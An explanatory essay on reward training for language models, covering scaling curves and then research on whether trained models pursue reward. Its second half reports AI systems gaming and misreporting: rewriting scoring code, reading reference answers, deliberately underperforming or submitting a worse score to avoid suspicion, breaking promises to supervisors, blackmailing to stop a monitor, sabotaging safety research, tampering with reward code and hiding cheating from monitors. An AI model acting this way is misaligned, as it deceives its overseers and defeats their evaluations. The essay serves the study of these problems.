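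Gains in per-step reliability also compound over long tasks. If a task needs 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 61% of the time. Training that only made each step more reliable would therefore give the model an ability it had lacked in practice.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tested whether training on short combinations of problems helps with longer ones. It joined pairs of existing problems so that a model had to solve them in sequence. Compared with ordinary reward training, this raised a small model's accuracy on sequences of three from 40% to 69%. Practice on two steps therefore carried over to three, but these figures measure average accuracy, so they don't show whether the base model could have solved the longer problems with many attempts.

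### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 hours of processor time to study how performance improves as reward training continues. They found that it follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ is the share before training, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling that performance approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

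Suppose a model starts at 21%, has a ceiling of 61%, and reaches the halfway point after 4,000 processor-hours, with B = 2.

| Processor-hours | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29% |
| 4,000 | 41% |
| 8,000 | 53% |
| 16,000 | 59% |
| 32,000 | 60% |

Doubling the compute from 4,000 to 8,000 hours adds 12 percentage points, but doubling it from 16,000 to 32,000 adds fewer than two. At that point, more training of the same kind would improve results too little to justify the compute.

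The ScaleRL training recipe was predictable enough that a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run matched its results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling on performance from 52% to 61%. A larger model also had a much higher ceiling and overtook a smaller one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

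These curves describe performance on new questions of the same kind as those in training. When Cheng and colleagues extended their runs to nearly twice the original compute, similar curves predicted scores well in mathematics but less reliably in programming and planning. A developer can't safely assume that a smooth curve for contest mathematics will predict performance in medical research.

In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models that predicted human games better also solved more puzzles after the same amount of reward training, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. When the compute budget was small, it was best to use most of it for pretraining, but the best share for reward training rose as the budget grew. For the smallest model in this comparison, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

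### How little each reward tells the model

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks in which a model must write more than a million tokens before it receives that verdict, so the reward provides less than one bit per million tokens. The essay estimates that this is about a millionth of the information available from pretraining for the same amount of computation, since in pretraining the model can learn from every token.

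R1-Zero's answers were much shorter, but its rewards still contained very little information compared with its pretraining data. It trained for 10,400 steps with 512 attempts per step, about 5.3 million in total. At one bit per correctness verdict, the rewards would fit in less than a megabyte. The base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if each token had provided only one bit, pretraining would have supplied nearly three million times as much information.

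Yet the reward stage raised the AIME score by more than 60 points. A small amount of information can make a large difference if it selects among approaches the model already knows, since choosing one of a thousand takes only about ten bits. So little information couldn't have taught R1-Zero all the mathematics and language it used. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes further evidence that pretraining supplies the abilities and reward training selects among them. In experiments that varied the pretraining data, the same reward training strengthened different behaviours depending on which ones pretraining had supplied.

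The bottleneck comes partly from GRPO, which uses only the reward to change the model. AIXI would also learn from a failed program's error message. A language model can read the message and try again, but it won't retain what it learned after the attempt ends unless a later reward reinforces what it did.

### Using reward from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, argue that developers should use reward much earlier in training. They believe that predicting text teaches a model superficial patterns and leaves reinforcement learning to start from a local minimum, a state that small changes can't improve although a much better one exists. They want to follow the example of AlphaZero, which surpassed AlphaGo, a program that had started by imitating people.

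Researchers tested language models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages, after giving them the rules and some examples. The tasks included printing two letters and sorting five items, which the models could easily do in familiar languages. Average accuracy was 12% in one language and 29% in the other. OpenAI's o1 had undergone extensive reward training and did best, which suggests that reward training can help even when it comes after pretraining. But even with ten examples, o1 sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time. These models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

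Their other main experiment used Go on a small 9×9 board. An agent trained only on reward won every game against one that had only imitated top players. It also played two agents that had first imitated people and then trained on reward. It won 66% of games against one and 92% against the other, which had been more heavily penalized for departing from human play.

The penalty weakens the comparison. Han and colleagues acknowledge that without it, and with unlimited training, both kinds of agent could reach the same optimal policy. They included it because language models trained without one may learn to produce meaningless text that still earns reward. But ScaleRL uses no such penalty, and Yue and colleagues found that adding one made pass@128 much worse. In the Go experiments, staying close to imitation may therefore have done more harm than starting with it.

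The digit experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives the proposal better support, since networks that began reward training with random settings avoided the loss of coverage seen in pretrained ones. But the networks had only ten digits to choose from. A language model might have 40,000 possible tokens at each step, so its chance of producing one particular five-token answer at random would be about one in 10²³.

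Han and colleagues agree that starting from scratch in ordinary language is infeasible. They propose training first on artificial tasks with a few symbols, then gradually increasing the vocabulary and difficulty. They would also keep knowledge in an external memory, so that a separate reasoning network could apply the same methods to new subjects. They didn't build such a system. In the chess experiments, models with little pretraining gained less from reward training, which is evidence against starting it very early. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) examines the more practical question of how early in pretraining developers can introduce reward.

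### Reward training in newer models

Developers have greatly increased the amount of compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues put the figure for R1-Zero at 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, says that the software company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its coding model Composer 1.5 than for pretraining the base model. Cheng and colleagues cite Meta's report that training scores for Muse Spark, which the company introduced in April 2026, rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps.

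The share of compute spent on reward training doesn't measure how much of the capability it produced, since reward training would have achieved little without the base model. A better comparison keeps the base model fixed. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. If the analysts are right, this is strong evidence that such training matters in frontier models. But it doesn't separate the effects of reward from those of imitation, and OpenAI is not the source of the claim.

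R1 solved 97.3% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, leaving little room for later models to score higher. Progress in software has been easier to see. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real faults in existing programs, R1 scored 49.2% in early 2025. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 87.6%, up from 80.8% for Opus 4.6. Digital Applied credits that last increase to training after pretraining, but the scores alone don't establish the cause. An engineer could fix most of the faults within an hour, so the test provides little evidence of how models would perform on projects that take days.

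Long software projects are harder to use for reinforcement learning, because each attempt takes longer to run and check. Guo and colleagues gave this as the reason R1 had improved so little over DeepSeek's previous model on software engineering. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, they relied on human examples and used reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps, because longer training against a reward model led to reward hacking. A model meant to cure a disease would have to carry out long projects and make judgements that no program can check.

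## Evidence on whether trained models pursue reward or the intended task

AIXI pursues reward by definition. GRPO and similar methods use reward only to adjust a network's weights, and the network need not represent or predict the reward. The theorems about agents that seize control of their reward therefore apply to a trained model only if training has made it pursue reward as AIXI does.

### Reward as a cause of habits

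Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training usually won't produce a "reward optimiser", which he defines as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. His first example is a person eating pizza. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Thoughts about reward itself become stronger only if the person was already having them.

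Turner then imagines a person training an AI to put rubbish in a bin. The person presses a button each time the AI succeeds, which strengthens the responses that led to the success. During training, the AI's network is mostly processing information about rubbish and bins, so the responses strengthened are responses to those. Later the AI may work out what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more inclined to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about clearing up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually replace that concern with another.

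Turner answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the bin is always in a blue room, training favours an interest in blue walls as much as an interest in reward, so we can't tell from selection alone which interest the agent will acquire.

Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy that earns the most reward, which would include tampering if tampering earns more reward. But the proofs assume that the agent explores enough to discover that policy, and Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A robot would learn from experience that rewiring the warehouse scanner increases its reward only if it tried it. AIQI, which never stops exploring entirely, could eventually do so by accident.

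Turner accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward. He considers this irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real training process converges to AIXI, though he offers no proof of this.

### Replies to Turner

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. This limit excludes agents such as MC-AIXI-CTW, which pursue reward by design because they search for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

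Cohen answers the rest of the argument with the example of an agent that must work out the scoring of one unfamiliar video game after another. An interest in whatever raises the score helps in every game, while an interest in rubbish is useless in most of them. Turner concedes that varied training might strengthen thoughts about reward on every task, while strengthening each narrower skill only on its own task, but adds that such training selects just as hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities.

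Language models also differ from the AI with the rubbish bin because they have read about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that the training can strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed the effect of pretraining. His essay refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it gives much weaker grounds for predicting what a language model will pursue.

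### When training favours reward-seeking

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat the question as one of competition. A motive gains influence over a model if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. They describe three kinds of motive that could all score as well as possible:

| Motive | Why it scores well in training | What the model might do in use |
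|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | It aims at the grader's verdict on every task | Probably keep acting as if someone were grading it |
| Scheming for a long-term goal | High scores help the model get deployed with its goal intact | Try to gain power |
| A patchwork of habits and drives | Each one scores well on some kind of task | Depends on the habits, but perhaps much the same as in training |

The motive that developers want, such as following instructions, does worse than these whenever disobedience earns more reward. Suppose the warehouse robot has two motives, delivering parcels and satisfying the scanner, and the first starts with 999 times as much influence as the second. In each round, training multiplies each motive's influence by the average reward it earns, which is a much cruder rule than GRPO's. If both earn 0.9, the ratio stays the same. But if the scanner sometimes accepts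 a parcel on the wrong table, so that the second motive earns 0.92, it catches up with the first after about 314 rounds.

The starting ratio of motives matters as much as the difference in reward. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which a hypothesis can fit the evidence perfectly and still be less likely than one with a much larger prior. In current models, much of that prior comes from pretraining. Many of these models probably finish training without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward. Training on varied tasks favours a single general motive, while using only a few kinds of reward may produce a separate drive for each.

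Developers also test models before release and retrain those that behave badly, which selects against models that openly pursue reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that this process could favour a model that cares about being deployed and will give up reward to look trustworthy. Such a model would be harder to detect, and AIXI would be a poor guide to its behaviour unless staying deployed also brought the most reward.

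### An agent that ran past the coin

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that most known cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact in frontier systems, where controlled study is impractical. Experimenters have therefore built situations in which a model pursuing reward would behave differently from one pursuing the intended task.

An early example comes from CoinRun, a platform game that Lauro Langosco and colleagues used in 2022. During training, the agent earned its reward by collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still jumped over obstacles competently but pursued something other than the coin.

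The agent ran past the coin, the only thing that would have earned it reward, so it wasn't seeking reward. It was following a habit that had been rewarded in training. The experiment can't show whether the agent had the right-hand wall as a goal or just a tendency to move right. Nobody had given the agent an instruction, so it hadn't misread one. The reward in training had never distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level.

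AIXI might make the same mistake once. "Reward comes from the coin" and "reward comes from the right-hand end" fit the training history equally well, and AIXI's prior might favour the second. But the first time it reached the end without the coin and received nothing, it would discard that hypothesis. The trained agent couldn't, because its weights no longer changed, so AIXI doesn't explain why the agent's mistake persisted.

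### Training models to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in realistic coding environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that these models went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to passing tests. They sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy was to add a sentence to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

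Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so that a correct solution would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to pass without solving the problem. They trained the model with GRPO, then measured its wider behaviour in three ways:

- **Automated audit.** Another language model drew it into 101 kinds of conversation and scored it on eight forms of misbehaviour.
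- **Monitor disruption.** The model learned that its operators were about to install a system to detect misalignment, and had information that it could use for blackmail to stop them.
- **Framing a colleague.** The model, acting as a trading assistant, could gain influence by inventing evidence that a human manager had broken the rules.

Misbehaviour rose as models learned to cheat, but not in models that never learned to. Five ordinary training runs that ended in cheating had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Models trained with the inoculating sentence also cheated, but their wider behaviour scored about as well as that of models that had never learned to cheat.

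Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate, and approved of its own cheating. But after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than the models trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, all higher than the five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 126.

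When Jose and Stastny used other documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat also adopted those views. The method could therefore create a new association, but it couldn't break the existing one between cheating and being bad. It also made the model slightly worse on the blackmail test before any reinforcement learning.

These results fit Turner's account better than they fit AIXI. The inoculating sentence didn't change which answers earned reward, so if the agent simply maximised reward, there would be no reason to expect the sentence to have such a large effect on unrelated behaviour. Blackmail didn't earn reward in training either. It seems that reward strengthened whatever the model associated with cheating, and the sentence changed those associations.

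The experiment can't rule out that a model misbehaved in the three tests because it imagined a grader who would approve. The hints in the prompt also make it unclear whether the model first cheated against its instructions or took the hints as permission.

How far cheating spreads also varies between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that after training on some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar ones more often, whether or not they were asked to. Qwen models showed a large increase only when explicitly asked to hack. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication of the Anthropic study in which inoculation had no measurable benefit. A general theory of reward-maximising agents does little to explain such differences, which probably come from pretraining and earlier fine-tuning.

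### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that pursues its grader's approval and a model that pursues what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by giving models false beliefs.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The measure is

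gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it) − (rate when the grader opposes it and the other party favours it)

The second party is necessary because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style may adopt it because it assumes users like it too. The researchers also avoided putting the preferences in the prompt, where a capable model might recognise them as a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote code in the style the user preferred.

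The study covered four stages of the training run behind OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The first experiments tested trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, as training went on, the model increasingly chose what the grader favored over what the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law called for. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's tendency to favor one side over the other changed comparatively little.

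A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late model already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Most of the gap arose because the model became more honest once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A similar gap appeared in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

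A fixed habit can't easily explain this, because the behaviour followed a belief the model had just acquired. Misreading can't explain all of it either. In one transcript, the model recalled that leadership wanted honesty, reasoned about what the grader would pass, and broke its promise anyway.

The late model therefore comes closer to AIXI than any other model in this section. AIXI also changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the source of reward change, and ignores everyone else's wishes unless they affect its reward. But AIXI would do both completely and in every setting, while the late model's preference for the grader was weaker on some coding tasks than on others.

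Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three models, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model was trained to please, although the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. Cheating and reward-seeking can therefore go together, but a model can also learn to cheat while becoming only slightly more inclined to follow graders' preferences.

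The method can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. It also doesn't test for reward tampering, since a model can care about a grader's verdict without trying to control the grader. The evidence about how reward-seeking grows comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

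### Cheating by leading models

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating by models that nobody had trained to cheat for an experiment. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, was testing them on software and AI research tasks. Some of them changed the scoring code or found the reference answer instead of doing the work. An early version of o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and in at least 30% on a second set, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring program in the second set. METR checked suspicious runs by hand and may have missed other cases.

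o3 often knew that this wasn't what the user wanted. After it produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried this. It still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said that it was helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thought the model could probably tell that the situation was contrived. On some other tasks o3 reliably thought its approach was acceptable, so misreading may explain those.

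METR points out that the model received no reward in these evaluations, so the cheating is evidence of what it had learned in training, where such behaviour was presumably rewarded. On one task the model often tried to read answers that weren't there. That looks like a habit from an environment where answers were available, though a model that strongly pursued a high score might also check for them. Observations like these can rule out the possibility that the model didn't know what the user wanted, but they can't distinguish habit from the pursuit of reward.

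OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined the model's written reasoning from the same o3 training run that Højmark and colleagues studied. On alignment tests, the share of reasoning that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also wrote more about "reward" and searched more often for a grader. But it rarely succeeded in hacking its training environments, so thinking about graders does not imply exploiting them. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed similarly high.

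The effect of later alignment training varied. In a test that tempted the model to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. In another test, where the model learned that a high score would stop its deployment, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% at the end of the capabilities run to 10.8% at release. AIXI would underperform only if it expected more reward from doing so, which it might if it had to stay in use to collect any. But the model might equally have been pursuing deployment itself, or following a pattern from stories about AI.

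Højmark and colleagues summarise reports on newer models. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. This is stronger evidence than reasoning alone, because it shows that the representation helped the model score well.

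Another case is harder to classify. Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. A simple habit of maximising its score wouldn't produce this behaviour. An agent like AIXI would do it if it expected to lose more reward by being caught than by scoring lower, but a model that wanted to avoid retraining would do it too.

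METR cites a finding by OpenAI that training models not to exploit a task can lead them to cheat in cleverer ways that a monitor is less likely to detect. Penalizing detected cheating would teach a reward-seeking model to hide it, but could have the same effect on a model that acts only from habit, because the penalty weakens only the habits that are detected. METR therefore warns that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, developers would need to check more carefully whether models had stopped reward hacking altogether.

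### Offering a model control of its reward

None of this cheating quite meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser. A model that makes a failing program pass its tests has found an unintended way to complete the task as scored, whereas a reward optimiser would take the reward even with no task attached. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing for this in 2024. They trained a model on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to game its tasks, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It changed that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This shows that a model can move from ordinary cheating to tampering with its reward without being trained to tamper, though this one rarely did, even after training that encouraged cheating.

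AIXI would do much better at tampering if it had learned what the code did and had enough steps left to benefit. The low rate suggests that the model wasn't pursuing reward the way AIXI does, though a 2024 model may have failed to recognize the opportunity.

Redwood Research proposes what it calls an honest test, in which developers openly offer a model full control of its own training in a sealed environment and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should do so, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards. A model that cares about staying in use or about the task should refuse. Setting the reward to the maximum would therefore suggest that the model cares about current reward, but a refusal could come from either of the other motives or from suspicion of a trick. Training the model to refuse might only teach it to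 distrust the offer.

Even a model confirmed to seek reward need not be as ambitious as AIXI with a long horizon. Redwood Research argues that the danger depends on which rewards the model pursues. A model that pursues only its score on one short programming task has little time to take control of anything, much like BoMAI in its sealed room. But if the model treats its whole period of use as one long task, taking control might raise its reward.
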